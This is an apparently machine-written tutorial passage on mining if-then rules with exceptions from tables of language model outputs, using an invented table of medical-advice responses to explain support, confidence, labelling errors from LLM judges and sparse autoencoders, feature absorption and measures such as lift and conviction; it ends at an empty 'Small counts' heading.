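# If-then rules with exceptions about model behaviour: support, confidence and multiple testing

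## Model outputs as a table, and rules that allow exceptions

Association rule mining is a branch of data analysis that searches a table of yes/no properties for regularities of the form "rows with X usually also have Y". In the textbook examples, each row is a shop purchase and each column is a product. The method works just as well on a language model's outputs, where each row is a response and each column is a property such as giving medical advice or refusing. Rules between the columns describe how the model behaves, and since models rarely behave the same way every time, most of the useful rules have exceptions. A rule that may have exceptions is usually called an "association rule", though the older name is "partial implication".

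Such rules are easy to compute, but even a modest table yields so many that the main difficulty is deciding which to believe.

### From responses to columns

An attribute is a yes/no property of an output, such as "names a dose", or of the prompt that produced it, such as "comes from a clinician". Both kinds can go in the same row. In formal concept analysis, a branch of lattice theory that Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s, the whole table is called a *formal context*, which consists of a set of objects, a set of attributes, and a relation that specifies which object has which attribute. Ignatov (2017), in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, illustrates the definition with four geometric figures as the objects and properties such as "has 3 vertices" as the attributes. Here the objects are responses, and the table omits anything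 that has no column. For example, a reply that mentions a doctor in its last line and a reply that urges the user to call an ambulance may both get a "yes" in the same column.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is a recent audit whose data fit this format. It collected 35,055 responses by sending 285 prompts about mental health cases to 41 models, three times each. Another language model judged whether each response recommended consulting a professional and whether it carried a disclaimer, such as not being a doctor. The prompts described the same cases from a clinician's, a caregiver's or a patient's point of view, so each row also has some prompt attributes. Some of the audit's results can be written as rules. "Caregiver or patient prompt ⇒ recommends a professional" holds for 95% of the responses it covers, and "clinician prompt ⇒ recommends a professional" for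 66%.

What a rule means depends on how the analyst defined the columns. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted a disclaimer only where the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, and deliberately left out phrases telling the user to consult a physician. So "please see your doctor" is a "yes" in one column of the mental health audit and a "no" in the disclaimer column of the other study. (Even with a clear definition, labellers get some responses wrong.)

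### What the rules are for

Sometimes one category contains another. Naming a dose of a medicine is one way of giving medical advice, so an analyst who counts 20 responses that name a dose and 200 that give medical advice should not add them up to 220. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies the same relation to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into separate features. It starts from the requirement that a state encoding "corgi" must also encode "dog", and its design runs the fine-grained part of the autoencoder only when the feature for the broader concept is active.

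In other cases one behaviour accompanies another even though their meanings are unrelated, which makes the rule hard to guess in advance. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes an experiment with two stages of fine-tuning, the second of which trained a target behaviour such as a strong preference for owls. An untargeted behaviour, naming the acacia as a favourite tree, never appeared after either stage alone. After both stages in sequence, the untargeted behaviours appeared at rates between 25% and 93% in all six combinations of model and behaviour pair. The experiment scored the two behaviours on separate responses, though, so a table with one response per row would miss the coupling. Each row would have to be a trained model or a long conversation to capture it.

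Rows can also be faults in AI agents, as in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), where the attributes are fault types, symptoms and root causes. One of its example rules has "execution loop" as the if-part and "incorrect termination condition" as the then-part, which helps a developer who can see the loop and has to find the cause.

### Support, confidence and exceptions in an illustrative table

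The table below summarizes 1,000 invented responses by one model, each to a different prompt. It records four attributes of each response: M (gives medical advice), D (names a dose), W (tells the user to see a professional) and R (refuses). Each row gives one combination of attributes and the number of responses with exactly that combination.

| M | D | W | R | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | 700 |
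| | | × | | 40 |
| × | | | | 50 |
| × | | × | | 130 |
| × | × | | | 4 |
| × | × | × | | 16 |
| | | | × | 40 |
| | | × | × | 20 |

The *support* of a set of attributes X is the number of responses that have all of them, whatever else they have:

$$s(X) = |\{g : g \text{ has every attribute in } X\}|$$

For M this is 50 + 130 + 4 + 16 = 200. Similar sums give 20 for D, 206 for W and 60 for R. Many writers divide by the number of rows, which makes the support of M 20%. The support of a rule X ⇒ Y, with premise X and conclusion Y, is the support of both sides together, $s(XY)$. For M ⇒ W that is 130 + 16 = 146 responses, or 14.6%. Adding an attribute to a set never raises its support. For example, 200 responses have M, 146 have M and W, and 16 have M, D and W.

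*Confidence* is the share of the responses with the premise that also have the conclusion:

$$c(X \Rightarrow Y) = \frac{s(XY)}{s(X)}$$

M ⇒ W has confidence 146/200 = 0.73, D ⇒ W has 16/20 = 0.80, and R ⇒ W has 20/60, about 0.33. Reversing a rule can change its confidence a lot. D ⇒ M has confidence 20/20 = 1, while M ⇒ D has 20/200 = 0.10, because most medical advice in the illustrative table names no dose. Balcázar (2010), in *Redundancy, Deduction Schemes, and Minimum-Size Bases for Association Rules*, prefers confidence to its many alternatives partly because educated users can read it as an observed conditional probability, P(Y given X). A rule may have an empty premise, and its confidence is then the overall rate of the conclusion, which for W is 206/1,000 = 0.206.

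An *exact implication* is a rule with no exceptions in the table, so that

$$s(XY) = s(X)$$

D ⇒ M has no exceptions in the table. Such a rule is sometimes true by definition, but we cannot tell from the table alone. *Relative Entailment Among Probabilistic Implications* (Atserias, Balcázar and Piceno, 2015) uses the records of the 2,201 people aboard the Titanic, where "crew ⇒ adult" holds in every case, although nothing in the definition of "crew" guarantees it. Similarly, a reply about how much chlorine to put in a swimming pool could count as naming a dose without being medical advice. One such reply would lower the confidence of D ⇒ M from 1 to 20/21, about 0.95.

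An exact rule can also have little evidence behind it. D ⇒ M has no exceptions, but it is based on 20 responses. Rudolph's *Formal Concept Analysis* gives a rule that mushrooms with a white veil and closely spaced gills have free gill attachment. This rule has exceptions, with a confidence of 99.60%, but it covers 78.52% of the specimens. For most purposes, it is better established than D ⇒ M.

A *partial implication* may have exceptions, and it holds at a threshold γ between 0 and 1 if

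$$c(X \Rightarrow Y) \ge \gamma$$

At γ = 0.7, M ⇒ W and D ⇒ W hold in the illustrative table, but R ⇒ W does not. An exact implication holds at any threshold. Terminology varies slightly, and Balcázar uses "implication" only for rules with confidence 1 and "partial rule" for the rest.

A *closed set* is a set of attributes to which nothing can be added without losing some of the responses that have it:

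$$s(X \cup \{a\}) < s(X) \quad \text{for every attribute } a \text{ outside } X$$

D on its own is not closed, because all 20 responses that have D also have M. M and D together are closed, because only 16 of those 20 responses also have W and none have R. Four attributes make 16 possible sets, counting the empty one, and nine of these are closed: the empty set, M, W, R, MW, MD, RW, MDW and all four together. Each of the other seven has the same support as the smallest closed set that contains it, so the supports of the nine closed sets determine all 16. This makes it possible to find a *basis*, a small set of rules from which all the others follow.

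### Premises that no response satisfies

No response in the illustrative table both refuses and gives medical advice, so the rule "R and M ⇒ D" has a confidence of 0/0, which is undefined. Balcázar sets it to 1 by convention, because the claim "all responses with R and M also have D" has no counterexample. The rule is *vacuously* true, as is "R and M ⇒ W". If the table had a column for "names no dose", the rule from R and M to that column would also be vacuously true. These rules reflect only the fact that refusal and medical advice never occurred together, and they carry no information about doses or warnings. A program that ranked rules by confidence alone would put them at the top. Requiring at least one supporting response removes them.

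Vacuous truth also explains why confidence leaves out most of the table. In logic, as Atserias and colleagues set out, a row satisfies an implication if it has both sides or lacks at least part of the premise. So 946 of the 1,000 illustrative responses satisfy M ⇒ W, since 146 have both attributes and 800 give no medical advice. Reporting 94.6% would make the model look far more careful than it is. Confidence counts only the 200 responses where the rule could fail, 54 of which break it.

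### Two origins

Luxenburger (1991) came to the idea from lattice theory. *Implications partielles dans un contexte* extends the existing theory of exact implications between attributes to "implications with a few exceptions", using relative frequencies to measure how nearly each one holds. It also looks for a minimal set of partial implications to represent the rest and gives an upper bound on the size of that set.

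Two years later, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) at IBM arrived at nearly the same kind of rule in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*. They worked from supermarket records, which bar codes had recently made detailed enough to be worth searching. In their example, 90% of purchases with bread and butter also include milk. Their rules allow only one item in the conclusion. They also set a minimum support, so the search ignores any set of items that appears in too few purchases. They did this partly to reduce computation, since m items form 2^m sets and m can easily exceed 1,000 in a supermarket, and partly because a shop has little use for a rule about a handful of purchases.

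### What the rows are a sample of

Support and confidence describe the rows in the table. An analyst usually wants to know about the model, so the rows have to be a sample from a wider population. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for benchmark scores in *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and the two need different estimates of uncertainty. For the illustrative table, the wider population is the set of responses that this model would give, at these sampling settings, to prompts like these 1,000.

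All three restrictions matter, the choice of prompts perhaps most of all. Flathers and colleagues found that 85% of all responses recommended a professional, but that figure depends on clinicians' prompts making up exactly a third of the total. If they had made up half, the same behaviour would have produced about 80%. Topic can matter even more. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo attached a disclaimer to 26.3% of its answers. That figure is the average across five equally large groups of questions, with rates ranging from 80.7% for mental health to 0.3% for medication safety and drug interactions.

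Rates also differ between models. In the mental health audit, 21 of the 41 models said they were not a doctor, or something similar, in fewer than 2% of responses, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. The overall rate of 11% describes none of these models well. Rates can change between versions too. Sharma and colleagues report that disclaimers fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model in the 2022 figure, so some of the fall may come from testing different models. A rule found in one model's outputs therefore needs checking again on its successor.

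Sampling settings matter because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. NIST splits the variation in results into variation between questions and variation within a single question. A table with one response per prompt, like the illustrative one, cannot separate the two. In such a table, a prompt that always produces a warning looks the same as one that produces a warning half the time and happened to do so in the recorded response. Both medical studies submitted every prompt three times, which shows the variation within a prompt. But three answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 35,055 rows contain less information than 35,055 unrelated prompts would.

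### Chance rules and vanishing categories

Even a representative sample can contain rules that hold only in the sample. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, point out that two events may always occur together in the data and still be independent in the population. This happens easily when categories are small. Suppose that three responses have a rare attribute, and that an unrelated attribute has an even chance of appearing in any response. The unrelated attribute will appear in all three with probability 1/8. If the table has 100 such columns, the analyst should expect 12 or 13 exact implications from the rare attribute, all false outside the table.

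A rule with high support and high confidence can still be a negative dependency, meaning that the conclusion is less likely when the premise holds than it is overall. This can happen when the conclusion is so common that confidence stays high anyway. Hämäläinen and Webb cite a result on Covtype, a standard benchmark dataset, where the top 197,183,686 rules by these two measures were all negative dependencies.

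Ignoring small sets does remove many coincidences, and Agrawal and colleagues defended their minimum support partly by arguing that "support corresponds to statistical significance". But it also removes rare categories. In the illustrative table, a minimum support of 5%, or 50 responses, excludes D and therefore D ⇒ M and D ⇒ W. It also excludes R ⇒ W, which only 20 responses support, so the only remaining rules between attributes link M and W. The four responses that name a dose without sending the user to a professional are lost too. They are 0.4% of the table and quite possibly the ones a safety team most wants to know about, but a threshold low enough to keep a set of four would also keep many of the coincidences it was meant to remove.

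## How attributes are assigned and how labelling errors distort rules

The counts in the illustrative table depend on every cross being correct. In practice, a person or a program labels each response for each attribute, and some of those labels are wrong. An error rate that looks negligible for a single column can badly distort a rule, particularly when the premise is rare.

### Where labels come from

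Human coders compare each response with a written definition. They are slow and expensive, so analysts tend to use them mainly to check labels from other sources, treating the human answer as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats human labels this way, assuming that coders agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements.

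A language model acting as judge receives the same definition in a prompt and outputs yes or no. This is cheap enough to label tables with tens of thousands of rows, such as the one in the mental health audit by Flathers and colleagues.

Labels can also come from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a language model's internal activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to one recognizable concept, such as Arabic text, so each can serve as a column. Activations are numbers, so the analyst must choose a threshold above which a feature counts as present. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes each feature's highest activation in a text, converts it to yes or no, and uses a language model to check the findings.

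An autoencoder fills in thousands of columns in one pass, but it is rarely the most accurate way to fill in a column the analyst can already name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarize two large comparisons. On 113 classification tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. On 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues found four simpler methods that beat the autoencoder, including prompting a language model. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to specify. For rule mining, this suggests using autoencoders to propose columns and a judge or a trained classifier to fill them in.

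### Measured error rates

A yes/no label has two error rates. The miss rate m is the share of responses with the attribute that the label fails to mark, and the false-positive rate f is the share of responses without the attribute that it marks. Many papers report sensitivity, 1 − m, and specificity, 1 − f. Youden's J is 1 − m − f, which equals 1 for a perfect label and 0 for a label unrelated to the attribute.

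*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J on exam questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two larger ones, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether each answer was correct. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology, where both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Grading a biology answer is harder than noticing a dose, and stronger judges exist, so these figures shouldn't be carried over to an attribute like D. But they show that one judge can have very different error rates on two models' outputs.

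Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested feature detectors by collecting texts that activate a feature, asking a language model to write ten similar ones, and counting how many of the new texts also activated it. Average sensitivity, the share that did, was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Some features did much worse. In one large autoencoder, 82 of the 1,347 features that had clear meanings by an automated test responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. The experiment measured only misses. It also excluded features that appeared fewer than 15 times in two million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so sensitivity may be lower for rare categories.

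Tian and colleagues also asked human raters to judge whether texts matched a feature's examples. The raters accepted 96% of the 24 texts that activated the feature and rejected all 16 control texts, which the language model had written for some other feature. This is only weak evidence that false positives are rare, since a rater with a false-positive rate of 17% would still reject all 16 about one time in twenty.

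### What errors do to confidence

Take a rule X ⇒ Y. Let p be the true share of responses with X, c the true confidence, and r the rate of Y among responses without X. Assume for now that each label's errors depend only on whether its own attribute is present. The responses that carry the X label are then a mixture, of which the genuine share is

$$\pi = \frac{(1-m_X)\,p}{(1-m_X)\,p + f_X(1-p)}$$

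The genuine ones have Y at rate c and the rest have it at rate r, so the true rate of Y in the mixture is

$$\tilde{c} = \pi c + (1-\pi)\,r$$

The Y label marks most of the responses that have Y and a few that don't, which gives the observed confidence:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = f_Y + (1 - m_Y - f_Y)\,\tilde{c}$$

The factor in brackets is the J of the Y label. With a J of 0.09, the lowest in the biology test, rules with true confidence of 1 and 0 would differ by only 9 percentage points in observed confidence.

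In the illustrative table, D ⇒ M is exact, with a confidence of 1. Suppose the D label catches all 20 true cases but also wrongly marks 1% of the other 980 responses, which adds 9.8 on average. Of the 29.8 responses labelled D, 67% are true cases. Since 180 of the other 980 responses give medical advice, 1.8 of the 9.8 false cases do too, so 21.8 of the responses labelled D have M and 8 don't. Suppose also that the M label misses 5% of responses with M and wrongly marks 1% of those without. It marks 0.95 × 21.8 + 0.01 × 8 = 20.79 of the responses labelled D, so the observed confidence is 20.79/29.8, or about 0.70.

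Most of that fall in confidence comes from errors in the premise label, D. Correcting only the D labels would give a confidence of 0.95, while correcting only the M labels would give 0.73, even though M has more errors (about 18, against 10 for D).

The same false-positive rate hardly affects a rule whose premise is common. If the M label has the errors above and the W label is perfect, the confidence of M ⇒ W falls only from 0.73 to 0.70. False positives come from responses that lack the premise, and when the premise is rare, nearly all responses lack it. When an attribute's frequency is about equal to its label's false-positive rate, roughly half of the labelled responses don't have the attribute. Only four responses name a dose without sending the user to a professional, so a detector for them with a 1% false-positive rate would return about 14 hits, 10 of them wrong.

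Missing a premise does less harm than assigning it wrongly. A missed response drops out of both the numerator and the denominator of the rule's confidence, so misses lower support but leave confidence unchanged if the missed responses are typical. This is a reason to set a strict threshold for premises. If a stricter D label caught only 15 of the 20 true cases but was wrongly assigned to 0.1% of the others, the observed confidence of D ⇒ M would be 0.90, with the same errors in M.

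### Errors that two labels share

When a single judge fills in several columns, it is hard to defend the assumption made so far, that errors in one column are independent of errors in another. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, including a response's length and its sentiment, and found that even strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several. If a response's length misleads a judge about one attribute, it may well mislead the judge about others.

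No response in the illustrative table both names a dose and refuses, so D ⇒ R has a true confidence of 0. Suppose the judge wrongly labels ten responses as D and ten as R. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, they will rarely fall on the same response, and the observed confidence is about 0.03. If the judge wrongly gives both labels to the same ten responses, 30 responses are labelled D, ten of these are also labelled R, and the observed confidence is 0.33. That is nearly five times the overall rate of R, and the rule comes entirely from the judge's errors. Collecting more responses won't reveal this, because the judge will keep making the same mistake.

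Shared errors can also hide exceptions. If a judge treats any quantity of any chemical as medical advice, it will mark a reply about swimming-pool chlorine as both D and M, so the one response that breaks D ⇒ M will appear to support it.

Using a different judge for each column reduces the problem at little extra cost, though two models may still share biases. In the mental health audit, one judge assigned both the professional recommendation and the disclaimer, so a rule linking those two columns would need this kind of check.

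### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders have their own systematic error, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. They call one feature the parent of another if it must be active whenever the other is, which makes child ⇒ parent an exact implication. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a "short" feature is a child of "starts with S". Training penalizes the autoencoder for every active feature. The autoencoder can reduce this penalty by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general feature no longer marks every word that starts with S.

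Researchers first produced absorption in an autoencoder using four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one rare feature occurred only alongside a common one, the detector for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rare one was present. The researchers then found a "starts with S" feature in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". Switching off the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the first letter, which confirmed that this feature carried the first-letter information. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

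Absorption affects some rules much more than others. Suppose a feature for M fails to activate on all 20 illustrative responses that name a dose. Its miss rate is only 10%, and the confidence of M ⇒ W barely changes, from 0.73 to 130/180, or about 0.72. But the confidence of D ⇒ M falls from 1 to 0, whereas random misses at the same rate would have left it at 0.90. Good average sensitivity therefore doesn't guarantee that rules expressing a category hierarchy will hold, because those are the rules that absorption breaks. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as a nonzero chance that the parent feature fails to activate on its child concept. In rule terms, this means that child ⇒ parent has a confidence below 1.

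The original measurements of absorption were probably too low, because Chanin and colleagues counted only cases where the general feature did not activate at all and a single specific feature had clearly taken over its role. *SAEBench* (2025) also counts partial absorption. Most of the evidence still concerns first letters, though *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures absorption in families of concepts.

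Changing the training can greatly reduce absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained the first few thousand features to reconstruct the activations without the later, more specialized ones. At an average of 40 active features per token, absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05. Training took about 50% longer, and the reconstruction explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%. However, Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity declined with size in these autoencoders too, so the change doesn't remove misses in general.

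Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, kept absorption about as low with a design that lets a child feature fire only when its parent does. In labels from such a detector, child ⇒ parent always holds because of the design, so the rule is not evidence about the language model. Cao and colleagues also show that high confidence between ordinary features can be meaningless. A feature for words about time was active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Its activation was weak, but it counted because the usual threshold includes anything above zero. Another feature, with no discernible meaning, was active on 20% of tokens and looked like the parent of most features they could interpret.

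Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something different, where the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear. Suppose k specific concepts from one family are present, each differing from the family's shared direction by an amount α, and each active feature costs λ. Coding them separately costs λk. Using only the general feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper once

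$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings. Autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a very small language model, showed the expected pattern across families of words. In a table of responses, this failure would remove the entire D column. The formula doesn't cover the case of "short", because with only one specific concept (k = 1) the general feature never gives a lower training loss.

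### Remedies and what they cost

The basic remedy is to check a subsample by hand. A random 200 of the 1,000 illustrative responses would include only about four that name a dose, which is too few to estimate the miss rate of D. The false-positive rate is also hard to estimate, because two errors among 200 responses without D are compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. It is better to sample by label, reading all 30 or so responses labelled D to find every false positive, and a random sample of the rest to estimate the misses roughly. This takes a few hundred readings per attribute, and Fiedler's results suggest repeating the check for each model.

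With error rates in hand, the analyst can run the derivation backwards. For a single attribute with observed share $\hat{p}$, the corrected share is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

For D this gives (0.0298 − 0.01)/0.99 = 0.02, which matches the true count of 20 responses. The same formula removes the M label's errors from the observed confidence of D ⇒ M, raising it from 0.70 to 0.73. Solving $\tilde{c} = \pi c + (1-\pi)r$ for c then gives c = 1. These corrections depend on knowing the false-positive rate f. If f were 0.1%, the corrected count for D would be 29, and if it were 3.6%, the count would be negative.

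The correction works well for common attributes. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 200 hand-labelled examples, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did. The corrected intervals can be wide, with widths of 0.18 to 0.27 for real comparisons between chatbots. On those comparisons, none of the seven judges they tried did better than using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly, although one did on an easier benchmark. If the judge's miss rate and false positive rate are equal, both must be below about 15% for the judge to help.

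The correction also assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the true label. Fiedler reports a case where this assumption fails. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw judgments placed it about 12 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates widened that gap to 22 to 33 points. A method called PPI++, which starts from each model's own hand-labelled average and adjusts it using the judge, correctly placed Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. PPI++ needs a separate set of human labels for every model.

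Relabelling only the exceptions takes much less work. In the worked case, about nine responses appear to break D ⇒ M, and relabelling them restores the confidence to 1. But this method can only raise a rule's confidence, because nobody rereads the responses that seem to conform. Suppose the W label is wrongly applied to one of the four illustrative responses that name a dose without sending the user to a professional. D ⇒ W then has an observed confidence of 17/20 instead of 16/20, and rereading its three apparent exceptions won't reveal the fourth. With a premise this rare, it is worth reading every response labelled D, which takes about 20 more readings than checking the nine exceptions to D ⇒ M.

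## Measures of a rule's strength beyond support and confidence

Even when every label is correct, a rule can have high confidence just because its conclusion is common. If 95% of a model's outputs are in English, "mentions a bank ⇒ in English" will have a confidence of about 0.95, and so will a rule with almost any other premise. A rule whose premise covers 50 outputs and is unrelated to language will still pass a confidence threshold of 0.9 about 96% of the time.

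Ranking rules by confidence favours those whose conclusion is common anyway. Kirchgessner, Leroy and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Interestingness Measures in Practice*, used confidence to rank rules from customer groups to product categories in a year of receipts from 1,884 French supermarkets, and the top ten rules all had dairy as their conclusion. Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, simulated a grocery shop where customers chose every product independently, so no real rules existed. Confidence still rose with the popularity of the product in the conclusion, and the same effect dominated the real sales data they had modelled the simulation on.

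A rule with a common conclusion can also have high confidence despite a negative dependency between its condition and its conclusion. In the illustrative table, 940 of the 1,000 responses do not refuse. The rule "W ⇒ does not refuse" has a confidence of 186/206, or 0.90, which is below the overall rate of 0.94. Responses that tell the user to see a professional are therefore more likely than average to be refusals.

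### Comparing a rule with independence

The usual remedy is to compare the observed count with the count expected if X and Y were *independent*, meaning that P(XY) = P(X)P(Y). If M and W were independent in the illustrative table, 200 × 0.206 = 41.2 responses would have both, but 146 do.

*Lift* is the ratio of the observed count to the expected one, which equals the confidence divided by the overall rate of the conclusion:

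$$\text{lift}(X \Rightarrow Y) = \frac{P(XY)}{P(X)P(Y)} = \frac{c(X \Rightarrow Y)}{P(Y)}$$

For M ⇒ W this is 146/41.2 = 3.54. A lift of 1 indicates independence, and a lift below 1 indicates a negative dependency.

*Leverage* is the difference instead of the ratio:

$$\text{leverage}(X \Rightarrow Y) = P(XY) - P(X)P(Y)$$

For M ⇒ W it is 0.146 − 0.0412 = 0.105, or about 105 more responses per 1,000 than independence predicts.

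*Conviction* compares exceptions. It divides the number expected under independence by the number observed:

$$\text{conviction}(X \Rightarrow Y) = \frac{1 - P(Y)}{1 - c(X \Rightarrow Y)}$$

Under independence, we would expect 158.8 of the 200 responses with medical advice not to send the user to a professional. Only 54 don't, so conviction is 158.8 / 54 = 2.94. A rule with no exceptions has infinite conviction.

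*Normalized pointwise mutual information* (NPMI) is the logarithm of lift, divided by the largest value that logarithm could take for the observed P(XY):

$$\text{NPMI}(X, Y) = \frac{\log \text{lift}(X \Rightarrow Y)}{-\log P(XY)}$$

It is 1 when the attributes only ever occur together, 0 under independence, and −1 (as a limit) when they never occur together.

The *adjusted Pearson residual* measures the gap between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations. With n responses,

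$$z = \frac{n\,P(XY) - n\,P(X)P(Y)}{\sqrt{n\,P(X)P(Y)\,(1-P(X))\,(1-P(Y))}}$$

The square of z is the chi-squared statistic of a standard significance test. If two attributes are independent and the expected counts are not too small, z should fall between about −2 and 2 in 95% of samples.

| Measure | M ⇒ W | R ⇒ W | D ⇒ M | M ⇒ D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.73 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Lift | 3.54 | 1.62 | 5 | 5 |
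| Leverage | 0.105 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Conviction | 2.94 | 1.19 | infinite | 1.09 |
| NPMI | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Adjusted residual | 20.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The rule R ⇒ W has a confidence of only 0.33, but refusals mention a professional 1.62 times as often as responses in general. The effect on the whole table is small, at fewer than eight extra responses.

Lift is hard to compare across conclusions because its maximum varies. Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, note that lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of P(X) and P(Y). If 95% of outputs have the conclusion, even an exact rule has a lift of only 1.05. Conviction works better for such common conclusions. A rule whose premise raises the rate from 95% to 99% has a lift of 1.04 but a conviction of 5, because exceptions are a fifth as common.

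### Divergence

*Divergence* is the rate of some outcome within a subgroup minus the overall rate. For a yes/no outcome this is

$$\Delta(X \Rightarrow Y) = c(X \Rightarrow Y) - P(Y)$$

so M ⇒ W has a divergence of 0.73 − 0.206 = 0.524, and R ⇒ W one of 0.127. Multiplying divergence by the share of responses with the premise gives leverage. A big shift in a small subgroup can therefore have the same leverage as a small shift in a big one.

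Audits of older kinds of AI system have also used this measure. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. COMPAS wrongly marked as high-risk 9% of all defendants who did not go on to reoffend, but 68% of those who were men under 25 with more than three prior offences, a divergence of 0.59. The program found this subgroup by searching every combination of attributes that covered at least about 100 people, so nobody had to nominate it beforehand. It then divided the divergence among the attributes. Age and prior offences accounted for most of it, and sex contributed little.

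The COMPAS rates leave out defendants who did reoffend, since a false alarm is impossible for them. Audits of model outputs often need the same kind of restriction. Compared with all responses in the illustrative table, those that name a dose have a divergence of 0.80 − 0.206 = 0.594 for W. Compared only with other responses that give medical advice, a fairer standard, they have a divergence of 0.80 − 130/180, or about 0.08. Nearly all of the apparent extra caution about doses is just the model's usual caution about medical advice. (Confidence boost makes a related comparison, between a rule and its simpler versions.)

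### Direction

D ⇒ M and M ⇒ D have the same lift, leverage, NPMI and residual, because swapping X and Y leaves those formulas unchanged. Confidence, conviction and divergence depend on the rule's direction. A claim that one category contains another, such as that naming a dose is a kind of medical advice, also has a direction, so the symmetric measures can't be evidence for which category contains the other.

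But a difference between the two confidences is not enough to show containment. From the definition,

$$\frac{c(X \Rightarrow Y)}{c(Y \Rightarrow X)} = \frac{P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

so the rule from the rarer attribute to the commoner one always has the higher confidence, even when the two are unrelated. R ⇒ W has a confidence of 0.33 and W ⇒ R about 0.10, and nobody would conclude that refusing is a kind of referral. What supports containment is a confidence close to 1 in one direction, well above the overall rate of the conclusion, and much lower in the other.

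Conviction magnifies differences in confidence near 1. This helps in comparing rules with very few exceptions, but it also makes conviction sensitive to single labels. The one swimming-pool reply that would lower the confidence of D ⇒ M to 0.95 would lower its conviction from infinity to about 17.

### Responses with neither attribute

Most responses in a broad sample have neither a given rule's premise X nor its conclusion Y. A measure is *null-invariant* if adding such responses leaves it unchanged. Confidence is null-invariant, because it uses only the responses with the premise. Lift, leverage, conviction, NPMI, the adjusted residual and divergence all change, because each depends on the total number of responses.

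This can reverse a finding. Suppose the analyst had left out the 700 illustrative responses that have none of the four attributes, perhaps because their prompts seemed off-topic. Refusals would still mention a professional a third of the time, but the overall rate of W would rise from 0.206 to 206/300, or 0.69. The lift of R ⇒ W would drop from 1.62 to 0.49, and its adjusted residual from 2.5 to −6.6. So refusals mention a professional more often than the model's responses in general, but less often than its responses to this narrower set of prompts. Both statements are correct, but if a report gives the lift without describing the comparison group, readers can't tell which comparison it refers to.

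Hahsler (2015), in *A Probabilistic Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules*, calls null-invariance desirable. Grissa, Guillaume and Mephu Nguifo (2010), in *Combining Clustering techniques and Formal Concept Analysis to characterize Interestingness Measures*, list a fixed value under independence, such as 1 for lift, as a desirable property. No useful measure can have both properties. Any two attributes that overlap will be independent (apart from rounding) for some number of responses with neither attribute. For example, if removing such responses cut the total from 1,000 to 618, R and W would be exactly independent, since 60 × 206/618 = 20. A null-invariant measure keeps the same value however many responses have neither attribute, so no value can be specific to independence.

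### Small counts

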